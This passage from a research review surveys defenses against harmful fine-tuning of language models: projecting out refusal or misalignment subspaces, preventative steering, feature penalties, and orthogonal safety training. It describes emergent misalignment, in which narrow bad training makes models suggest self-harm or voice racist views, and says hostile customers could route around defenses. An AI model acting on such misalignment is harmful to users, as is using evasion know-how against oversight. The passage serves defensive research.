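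Shrinkage is a weaker explanation for SaLoRA. Its projector blocks only 32 output directions, fewer than 1% of the total, and the optimizer can compensate by making the update larger in the others. The projector would shrink the update much only if the update were heavily concentrated in those 32 directions. That is possible because a rank-16 update has few output directions of its own, but settling the question would require measuring the size of the final updates. The evidence that SaLoRA works is also weaker than the evidence for AsFT. Li and colleagues trained only on harmless data, and when Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA for their GuardSpace comparison, it performed worse than every baseline they reported.

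There is some evidence that the choice of directions matters on the input side. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) rewrote each weight matrix in a basis built from the activations that enter it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They froze the 10% of coefficients with the largest safety gradients and trained the rest. Averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, their harmfulness measure on Llama-2-7B was 14.7, compared with 53.8 for unrestricted fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the original weights gave 34.0, and even freezing 50% gave 18.4. The two 10% runs left the optimizer the same share of numbers to change, so that share can't explain the difference between them. The difference could still come from a smaller final update, or from an advantage that any rotated basis would have, which a random rotation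 would test.

The disagreement over whether to keep or remove the safety component of the update is therefore probably smaller than it seems. AsFT and Safe LoRA seem to suppress most of the update regardless of direction, so their success is weak evidence that updates within the alignment subspace are safe. SaLoRA and GuardSpace rest on more specific claims about direction, which a control with random subspaces would test directly.

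## Removing directions tied to broad misalignment

Refusal is a fairly narrow behavior, so a small subspace might control it even if broader dispositions are spread through the whole model. Researchers can test this possibility on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by fine-tuning models to answer coding requests with code containing hidden security flaws. According to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the models then suggested self-harm and expressed racist and sexist views in answers to questions unrelated to code. This differs from losing refusal, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, because an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

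Researchers usually test for broad misalignment by asking the model open-ended questions and having a judge model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment grade is below 30 and its coherence grade is at least 50, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

Emergent misalignment is harder to produce than loss of refusal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoids it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Most experiments below therefore use Qwen2.5 models and datasets of bad medical, financial or sports advice, which produce a stronger effect in small models than insecure code does.

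### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks unwanted directions in the activations while the model trains. It has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model without protection, and compare its activations with the original's.
2. Find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Keep the ones that appear to represent the unwanted behavior.
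3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time projecting those directions out of its activations on every pass.
4. Remove the projection and use the model normally.

Let $P$ project onto the unwanted directions. Later layers receive $h'=(I-P)h$ instead of $h$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_h\mathcal L=(I-P)\,\nabla_{h'}\mathcal L.$$

The gradient that reaches earlier layers through $h$ has no component along the unwanted directions, so training does not directly strengthen them. Activations along these directions can still change as a side effect of other updates, and they can affect later layers again once the defender removes the projection.

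*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. A practical weakness is that the defender needs a misaligned model before they can use the method.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by finding the directions in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf runs the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, the difference in activations reflects the described character. Nadaf keeps the four strongest directions of these differences in each of four domains. The resulting subspaces overlap by 0.51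 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

Projecting this "persona subspace" out during training on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Most of the weight-space papers lack this kind of control. But the persona subspace may hold a much larger share of the activations than a random one, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for that share.

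The projection also stopped the model from doing its intended task, which was to give bad advice in its training domain. The rate fell from 90% to zero. A provider might welcome this loss, but the result doesn't show whether the projection removed misalignment or the more general ability to play a bad character. A harmless fine-tune kept its full task score under the same projection, but Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence because the task score comes from the same alignment grades as the misalignment rate.

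### Adding the direction during training

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed almost the opposite intervention, preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training. They first compute a persona vector $e$, the average activation when the model answers under an "evil" system prompt minus the average under a "helpful" one. During fine-tuning they replace each activation $h$ at a chosen layer with

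$$\tilde h=h+\alpha e,$$

and after training they stop adding the vector.

A simplified one-variable model shows why this can work. Let $a$ be the strength of the trait in the activations, starting at 0, and suppose the training data fits best when later layers receive a strength of $c$. Ordinary training moves $a$ to $c$. With steering, later layers receive $a+\alpha$, so training stops at $a=c-\alpha$, and the model has less of the trait after steering ends than it would after ordinary training. Subtracting the vector would push $a$ to $c+\alpha$. Under projection, later layers receive 0 regardless of $a$, so changing $a$ would not improve the fit.

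Drake and Eberstadt's results fit the prediction about subtraction. They fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misalignment direction, and broad misalignment rose from 24% to 50% on average over three training seeds. Steering along random directions gave 16% to 19%. They conclude that removing the direction isn't a reliable method, but they subtracted a fixed vector, and Nadaf also points out that this differs from projecting the direction out. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to subtract a persona vector during training, but it is weak evidence against concept ablation.

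Kaczér and colleagues independently tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with mixing 5% harmless examples into the fine-tuning data, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the aligned model does. In the table, "broad" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the share of bad answers on the task the model was trained to do badly.

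| Training data | Broad: no defense | Broad: steering | Broad: added examples | Narrow: no defense | Narrow: steering | Narrow: added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 29.7% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |

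Each score comes from a single run, but the reductions in broad misalignment are too large and consistent to be noise. Steering preserved performance on the coding task but reduced it on all three advice tasks, probably because giving reckless advice draws on the same persona as the broad misbehavior, while writing insecure code is more of a separate skill. The added examples preserved performance on all four tasks, so a model can learn the narrow behavior without the broad one.

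On harmless tasks, steering didn't reduce scores after ordinary fine-tuning, but it did after reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it generates itself. Without steering, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised a 3B model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with stronger steering it fell to 38%. The steered model presumably generates worse answers, so it has less to learn from.

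### How much one direction explains

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets develop similar misalignment directions, and that a direction from one model can be used to suppress misalignment in another. If this holds generally, a defender could estimate the direction once and use it against datasets they have never seen.

Later studies differ on how similar the directions are. Nadaf compared three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and found that fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found much less similarity on Qwen2.5-32B. After rescaling the activations so that directions with large ordinary variation wouldn't dominate, they measured a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the directions for code and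 medical advice and at most 0.12 for the other pairs. Directions from repeated runs on the code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so training noise can't explain the low similarity between datasets.

The rescaling explains part of the disagreement. The financial and sports directions had a similarity of 0.57 without it and 0.04 with it. The two studies also measure different things, since Nadaf compares a model before and after fine-tuning, while Drake and Eberstadt compare misaligned answers with aligned ones.

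Drake and Eberstadt ran the more practical test of whether a direction from one dataset can suppress misalignment from another. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment by about half, but removing the code model's direction instead did not suppress it.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looks for shared components instead of shared directions. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different kind of bad advice, and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations toward misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models, which would almost never happen by chance. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows misalignment rates for both ablation experiments.

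| Model | What the experimenters changed | Before | After | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Removed the model's own direction | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medical | Replaced five heads | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, financial | Replaced five heads | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, sports | Replaced five heads | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A substantial part of the misalignment remained in every row. Drake and Eberstadt reduced it to 3.1% by removing the direction at all layers, but the answers became less coherent. Nadaf found an even weaker effect on a finished model: projecting out the persona subspace removed only 36% of the misalignment, although projecting out the same subspace during training had prevented all of it. Training may spread the disposition to other directions, or the later intervention may simply be weaker.

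There is better evidence that a small change can produce broad misalignment. When Nadaf added the persona subspace to the original model's activations, misalignment rose with the amount added, reaching 45.4%, which was higher than in the fine-tuned model. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

So broad misalignment is concentrated in a few directions in at least one model's activations, but the weight update that installs it need not be low-rank. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest components of a full fine-tuning update for bad medical advice, and misalignment increased steadily as they kept more, up to 256 per matrix. A defender who removed only the top few components would probably leave much of the misalignment in place. Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing two components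 per matrix was enough but restoring one activation direction was not.

### Misalignment that returns

A direction can be enough to cause misalignment without being the only route to it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by training for longer. They used a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and looked for features that fine-tuning on bad financial advice had changed. They kept 20 that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For a feature that fine-tuning strengthens, with activation $z_k$, they added the penalty

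$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

to the training loss, and they reversed the sign for features that fine-tuning weakens. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction.

After one epoch, a strong penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked on other kinds of bad data. A more moderate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six domains, while performance on the narrow bad tasks fell by only 4%. This makes it more likely that the total loss of the narrow task in Nadaf's experiment was avoidable.

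But as training continued, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran three tests to find out how.

- They froze all the layers after layer 20. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on later layers learning to work around the penalty.
- They replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's while the model wrote its answers. Misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer.
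- They repeated the search for features and found new ones that could control misalignment. Penalizing the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

The third test is good evidence that the original 20 features are not the only ones involved in broad misalignment. The result could also be partly due to training changing what those features represent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but good overall reconstruction doesn't show that those 20 features kept their meaning.

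A projection makes a direction unavailable to later layers, while a penalty only raises the training loss when the model uses it. This difference may explain why Nadaf saw no return of misalignment in a second epoch. But two epochs is a short test, and a hostile customer could request more.

Standard questions can also miss remaining misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three other defenses: diluting the bad data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and asking for the bad behavior in the training prompts so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. Models that looked safe in ordinary tests were still broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain contextual cues. None of these defenses uses projection, but a misalignment rate of 0.0% on standard questions could hide the same problem.

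### From activations to weights

These results don't carry over directly to methods that constrain weight updates. Nadaf found that projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient instead of the activations had no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. The constraint covered the matrices that add their outputs to the model's running activations, so in principle no update could write to the subspace directly.

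The change can still get there indirectly, because earlier updates change a matrix's input and the matrix's original weights pass that change on. This is the $W\Delta h$ term in Peng and colleagues' argument for CWAC. Projecting the activations blocks this route at the layers where the projection acts, but an output-side constraint on the updates does not. The comparison isn't exact, because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiment trained only two.

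Nadaf also tried to repair finished models by subtracting the persona component from three harmful adapters. This component made up only 0.3% of the update, and removing it didn't reduce the models' preference for misaligned answers. SaLoRA also limits what updates can write to directions found in activations, so training could get around that limit indirectly too, though SaLoRA targets refusal and uses different directions.

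A subspace built from the weight updates of misaligned models did somewhat better. Preventing new updates from writing to it reduced the preference for misaligned answers more than blocking a random subspace did. However, the judged misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

These experiments also involve a different threat. The training data causes broad misalignment as a side effect, and nobody chose the examples to get around the defense, so the high success rates apply to accidental misalignment. A hostile customer could look for examples that teach the same disposition through other directions, and the features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found after longer training suggest that such directions exist.

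## Whether the estimated subspace is specific to safety

Projecting out Nadaf's persona subspace prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn its narrow task. A refusal subspace could likewise be involved in ordinary learning as well as safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this most directly and concluded that the directions are not specific to safety.

They decomposed the alignment matrix $V$ for five open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5. Alignment training teaches much besides refusal, so they also trained base models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labeled for harmfulness. They then subtracted the base weights from the trained weights to get a separate "safety-tuned" subspace.

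They then fully fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. GPT-4o-mini graded the harmfulness of answers to 500 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, and accuracy on GSM8K measured how much mathematics the models had learned.

### Two measures of overlap

The *energy-kept ratio* is the share of an update's squared size that survives projection:

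$$\mathcal E_k(\Delta W)=\frac{\|P_k\,\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2},$$

where $P_k$ projects onto the $k$ strongest output directions of $V$. In the earlier two-by-two example, the output-side projection had a ratio of 0.8. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional output space keeps $k/d$ on average.

*Mode subspace overlap* compares the main directions of two matrices $A$ and $B$. The researcher chooses a share $\eta$ and keeps, for each matrix, the fewest output directions that hold at least that share of its squared size. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are these directions, $k_A$ and $k_B$ in number, then

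$$\mathrm{MSO}(A,B;\eta)=\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{\min(k_A,k_B)}.$$

The overlap runs from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (one subspace inside the other), and two random subspaces overlap by $\max(k_A,k_B)/d$ on average.

For example, let $A$ have strengths 3, 2 and 1 along the three axes of a three-dimensional space. The squares are 9, 4 and 1, so for $\eta=0.9$ it needs the first two directions, which hold 13/14 of the total. Let $B$ produce only multiples of $(0.6,0,0.8)$, so it needs one direction. The dot products of this direction with $A$'s two are 0.6 and 0, and the overlap is $0.36$. This is less than the 2/3 that random subspaces of these sizes would overlap by on average.

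### Keeping only the strongest directions

In their first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues projected each finished update onto the strongest directions of $V$ and added the result to the aligned model. If those directions were specific to safety, harmful updates should have an unusually large share of their energy in them, and mathematics updates should lose most of their effect after projection.

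The amount of an update's energy kept after projection onto the alignment subspace rose in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace, at about the same rate for harmful and mathematics updates. Random subspaces showed the same linear relationship. A defense that identifies dangerous updates by how much of them lies in the alignment subspace, as Safe LoRA's similarity score is meant to do, would therefore not have worked in these models.

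The strongest directions did have larger effects than random ones that kept the same energy. Ponkshe and colleagues used two controls, one with directions sampled at random from $V$ and one with directions from a random matrix. On Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the strongest quarter of the directions gave a mathematics accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.16 and 0.17 for the controls, and a harmfulness grade of 3.29, compared with 3.11 and 3.05. They infer that any update along these directions changes behavior a lot, for better or worse.

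The raw scores are hard to compare because fine-tuning changes accuracy and harmfulness by different amounts. The table below rescales the published scores so that 0% is the aligned model's score and 100% is the fully fine-tuned model's. It shows results with half of the directions kept, and "random" is the random-matrix control.

| Model | Mathematics: strongest | Mathematics: random | Harmfulness: strongest | Harmfulness: random |
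|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

The strongest directions beat random ones in every comparison, on both mathematics and harmfulness, so they aren't purely about safety. But their average advantage is about 12 points for mathematics and 24 for harmfulness. The ratio between these averages is very rough, because the published accuracies have only two decimals and a change of 0.01 on Qwen-2.5-7B corresponds to 14 points. Even so, the data fit the directions being partly specific to safety at least as well as they fit the claim that the directions amplify both kinds of learning equally.

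The harmfulness columns also weaken the case for methods that keep the part of an update inside the alignment subspace. On all five models, the half inside the strongest directions of $V$ preserved more harmfulness than a random half. Safe LoRA's sign problem would produce this result.

Mathematics is a questionable choice for the "unrelated" task. Alignment training raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.21 to 0.47 on Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 0.03 to 0.13 on Llama-3.2-1B, so $V$ already contains changes that help with these problems. Its strong directions could help further mathematics training even if some of them affected only refusal. A task on which alignment training had not changed accuracy would be a cleaner test.

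The safety-tuned subspace should avoid this problem, but the safety tuning had little effect. It lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness grade from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scores 1.74. Harmful fine-tuning then had little safety left to remove, and raised the grade only to 3.84. Keeping the strongest half of the directions preserved 27% of the mathematics gain and 53% of the added harmfulness, compared with 14% and 47% for random directions. The strongest directions therefore did not preferentially preserve harmfulness, but the harmfulness comparison rests on a difference of 0.02 in the grade. Because the safety-tuned model still answers most harmful requests, its subspace provides little evidence about where safety is.

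Ponkshe and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated their weight experiments on a Llama-3.2-1B model trained for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Removing the strongest directions

The second experiment is closer to what a defender would do. Ponkshe and colleagues took the update from the contaminated mixture and removed the part inside the alignment subspace, leaving $(I-P_k)\Delta W$. They report that accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the strongest directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

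The tables for this experiment seem to show something else. Their captions describe a "parallel" projection, which keeps the part inside the subspace, and the scores rise with the number of directions. On Llama-2-7B the grade is 1.77 with 1% of the directions and 2.74 with 99%, while the aligned model scores 1.74 and the fine-tuned one 3.08. Removing 1% of the directions should have left the grade near 3.08. Reversed column labels wouldn't explain this, because at several settings removing the strongest directions would then reduce accuracy less than removing random ones, the opposite of what the text reports. The tables therefore probably repeat the first experiment on contaminated data, and the removal results appear only as plotted curves.

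The table also differs between the main text and the appendix. With half of the directions, Qwen-2.5-1.5B has an accuracy of 0.55 in the main text and 0.52 in the appendix. The main text's row for the strongest directions is probably a copying error, because the whole row is identical to the one from the mathematics-only experiment. In the appendix, the strongest half has no consistent advantage in accuracy over the controls, with differences from −0.01 to 0.03, but it preserves slightly more harmfulness on all three Qwen models.

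Those differences are small because the whole range is small. Contaminated training raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's grade only from 1.55 to 2.16, on a scale that runs to 5. Assuming individual grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 between two projections could easily be noise. Llama-2-7B's results deserve more weight than the other models' because its range is much wider.

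If the plotted curves are right, they still pose a serious problem for defenses that remove the strong directions of $V$, because a random subspace offered at least as good a trade-off. An artifact is less likely because the projections didn't break the models or make them refuse everything. On the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within about one point at every setting, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Restricting the projection to a single layer didn't separate safety from mathematics either, at any of the ten layers tested in Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

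### Comparing updates and activations directly

Safety might occupy directions that the strongest part of $V$ misses. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the mode subspace overlap between the alignment, mathematics and harmful updates. They expected alignment and harmful updates to overlap most if there were a safety subspace, since both change safety, in opposite directions. (The measure ignores sign, so $V$ and $-V$ give the same overlap.)

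All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates were the most similar pair, and the alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair at any layer. In the safety-tuned models, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. This second result is more striking because the safety tuning and the harmful fine-tuning both used BeaverTails, and the shared subject matter should have made their updates more alike.

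The result for aligned models may reflect how the updates were trained. The mathematics and harmful updates come from short runs that start from the same weights and use the same optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs, so they may resemble each other whatever the training data. The alignment update comes from the developer's own, much longer training on other data.

The overlap measure also ignores small components. Suppose two updates share one direction with strength 10, and each has a private direction with strength 1. The shared direction accounts for 100/101 of each update's squared size, so at $\eta=0.95$ the measure includes only that direction and returns an overlap of 1. The private directions could still account for the entire difference in behavior. Wei and colleagues' results with ActSVD give this possibility some support, since the method could remove refusal with little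 loss of accuracy only after excluding the directions important for ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues did not apply such a filter to their subspaces.

Their last experiment compared activations. They ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models, stacked the activations at the last token, and compared the main directions of each set. If harmful prompts had a distinct subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap most with each other. Sometimes they did, but in some models the mathematics prompts overlapped more with a harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other. The findings held on Qwen-2.5-1.5B when they replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

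This doesn't support their conclusion that models don't separate safe and unsafe inputs linearly. Suppose every harmful prompt has an activation $(1,t)$ and every harmless one has $(-1,t)$, where $t$ varies widely with the topic. Both sets have nearly all their energy along the second axis, so their main directions coincide and the overlap is 1. Yet the sign of the first coordinate separates the two sets perfectly. Keeping every direction in the subspaces wouldn't reveal this separation either, because a subspace that contains $(1,t)$ also contains $(-1,-t)$.

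Two sets of prompts can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, uses the first coordinate, and Wei and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless instructions at many of Llama-2-7B-chat's attention heads.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their results are compatible with steering, in which researchers add or remove a direction to control refusal in a particular model. They object to the further assumption that such directions form a unique and stable subspace that a defender can edit without affecting other abilities. They name Safe LoRA and SaLoRA as methods that rely on this assumption. Their experiments directly test the kind of subspace Safe LoRA uses, which comes from $V$. The experiments are weaker evidence about SaLoRA and SPF, which get their subspaces from activations and gradients,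 because Ponkshe and colleagues did not project updates onto either of those subspaces.

The evidence suggests that the strongest directions of $V$ carry general learning as well as safety, so a defender can't isolate safety by selecting the strongest ones. It doesn't rule out the existence of some other linear subspace that is specific to safety.

### Safety training that leaves other abilities alone

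*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training can avoid the directions that ordinary abilities use. The researchers trained instruction-following models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no general data, and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, as judged by Llama-Guard-2, and two measures of ability.

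| Model | Safety training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
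| Mistral-7B | Full | 0.00% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

LoRA made Llama almost as resistant to jailbreaks as full fine-tuning did, with hardly any loss of ability. On Qwen and Mistral, it also preserved ability much better than full fine-tuning, but more jailbreaks still worked, so some of its advantage could come from training the models less far. Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models whose MMLU scores collapsed often refused harmless questions. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the collapses don't show that full fine-tuning destroyed the models' knowledge.

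They attribute LoRA's advantage to its safety update being closer to orthogonal to the original weights $W_0$. For each matrix, they took the eight strongest input directions of $W_0$ and of the safety update, and recorded the largest dot product between the two sets. This was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

A value below 0.1 is close to what chance would give. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of about 0.016 in absolute value. The largest of 64 such products is usually about 0.04, and the largest across all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.06. Mou and colleagues report no random baseline, but by this comparison their LoRA updates seem roughly unrelated to the model's main directions. The result that needs explaining is full fine-tuning's much higher value, which is far above chance.

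Their theory also requires a stronger condition than the one they measured. In the theory, two matrices don't interfere if their input subspaces are orthogonal. But a weight matrix normally responds to every input direction, including the weak ones, so no nonzero update can be orthogonal to all of them. For example, if $W_0=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and an update responds only to $(0,1)$, the update is orthogonal to the strongest input direction of $W_0$ but still changes the output for every input with a nonzero second coordinate. An update that avoids only eight of 4,096 directions can still interfere through the other 4,088.

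Two of their other measurements are better evidence that the safety update is selective. In most layers, the LoRA updates were larger than those from full fine-tuning but changed the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, so the smaller effect on harmless prompts can't be due to a smaller update. LoRA adapters trained for finance and programming, on 4,000 examples each, also overlapped more with the main directions of Llama-3.1-8B than the safety adapter did, and reduced general performance more. Most of the literature lacks this useful comparison with ordinary tasks. As with SPF's gradients, though, the difference between safety and the other tasks could reflect how uniform refusals are.

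*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) enforces the separation instead of measuring it afterwards. Its method reverses the roles in SafeGrad by removing from each safety gradient the part that would affect ordinary abilities.

1. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch from 200 examples of helpful answers, and another from 200 examples of truthful answers.
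2. Turn the two gradients into orthogonal directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length one.
3. Replace the safety gradient $g$ with $g-(g\cdot u_1)u_1-(g\cdot u_2)u_2$, and update the model with it.

A small step $\Delta\theta$ changes the loss on a reference set with gradient $g_i$ by approximately $g_i\cdot\Delta\theta$. The projected step makes this product zero for both sets and, of all the steps that do so, reduces the safety loss fastest. As Sun and colleagues say, the guarantee covers only those two losses and only small steps.

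The table shows results after supervised safety training followed by DPO. Jailbreak resistance is scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better in every row.

| Model and test | Original | Plain training | LoRA | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak resistance | 56.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 67.3 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 61.2 | 70.0 |
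| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreak resistance | 44.8 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 64.3 | 51.9 | 29.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 64.8 | 70.6 |

On Qwen, projection recovered nearly all the lost instruction following without reducing jailbreak resistance. On Llama, it recovered slightly more than half and reduced jailbreak resistance by five points. Qwen's MMLU score was slightly lower than with plain training, and the paper reports no error bars.

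The LoRA column contradicts the idea that LoRA inherently keeps safety separate, since LoRA did more damage here than full fine-tuning did. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA, ten times the rate Mou and colleagues chose, and their data and training stages also differed. Whether a low-rank update leaves other abilities intact evidently depends on how intensively one trains it.

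The projection removes only two directions from a space of more than seven billion. Removing two random directions would change almost nothing, so the benefit must come from these particular directions, and ordinary shrinkage is unlikely to explain it. But the directions may not represent helpfulness and truthfulness specifically. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy on short factual questions still rose from 0.8% to 3.4%, about the same as with the original sets. All these reference gradients may push the model towards answering instead of refusing. Projection would then mainly stop the safety training from teaching the model to refuse too much.

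The directions also have to be recent. When the researchers computed them only once, factual accuracy after supervised training was 1.0%, hardly better than with no projection.

### Installed safety and existing safety

The training method explains most of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their safety tuning, and Mou and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning on safety data overlaps heavily with a model's main directions. If the developers of Llama and Qwen changed all the weights during alignment training, with no constraint to keep safety separate, then safety in the released models is probably mixed with everything else.

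Training can put safety in a separate subspace, but this doesn't show that safety in existing models occupies one. In the earlier example, a model refuses when two signals sum to more than 1. If mathematics also uses the first signal, ordinary alignment training might still raise each signal to 0.7, while training that avoids the first signal would have to raise the second above 1, say to 1.4. Both models refuse. Protecting only the second signal keeps the model trained to avoid the first signal safe, but an attacker can stop the ordinarily trained model from refusing by deleting the first signal, which lowers the sum to 0.7.

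Both studies also began with models that already refused many harmful requests. Whatever produced those refusals was part of $W_0$ when Mou and colleagues measured its main directions. An update that avoids those directions may therefore also avoid the existing safety mechanism and add a second one. Measuring the overlap between the new safety update and $V$ would help show whether the new and existing mechanisms use the same directions, though a low overlap would be ambiguous because $V$ contains much besides safety.

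The constructive studies may be more useful to developers than to people defending existing models. A developer who installs refusal through a known low-rank update doesn't have to estimate the refusal subspace, and could keep later fine-tuning orthogonal to that update with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Neither study tried this. Both tested their models against jailbreak prompts, not against further training on harmful data, so it is unknown whether refusal installed this way is easier to preserve.

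## Projection compared with plain shrinkage, and under adaptive attack

If safety in released models is mixed with other abilities, projecting onto the strongest directions of $V$ can't isolate it. Projection could still be a useful repair if it removes more of the damage than shrinking the update by the same amount would. Neither the Safe LoRA paper nor the CSULoRA paper makes that comparison. Lee and colleagues made it on Llama-3.1-8B, using both attacks that ignored defenses and attacks designed to defeat one.

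### Shrinking an update without turning it

The two ordinary attacks both removed refusal completely. One changed all seven large matrices in each layer, and the other was a shorter run that changed only the attention matrices. Lee and colleagues repaired each update with a variant of Safe LoRA's projection, which multiplies the update on the output side by

$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

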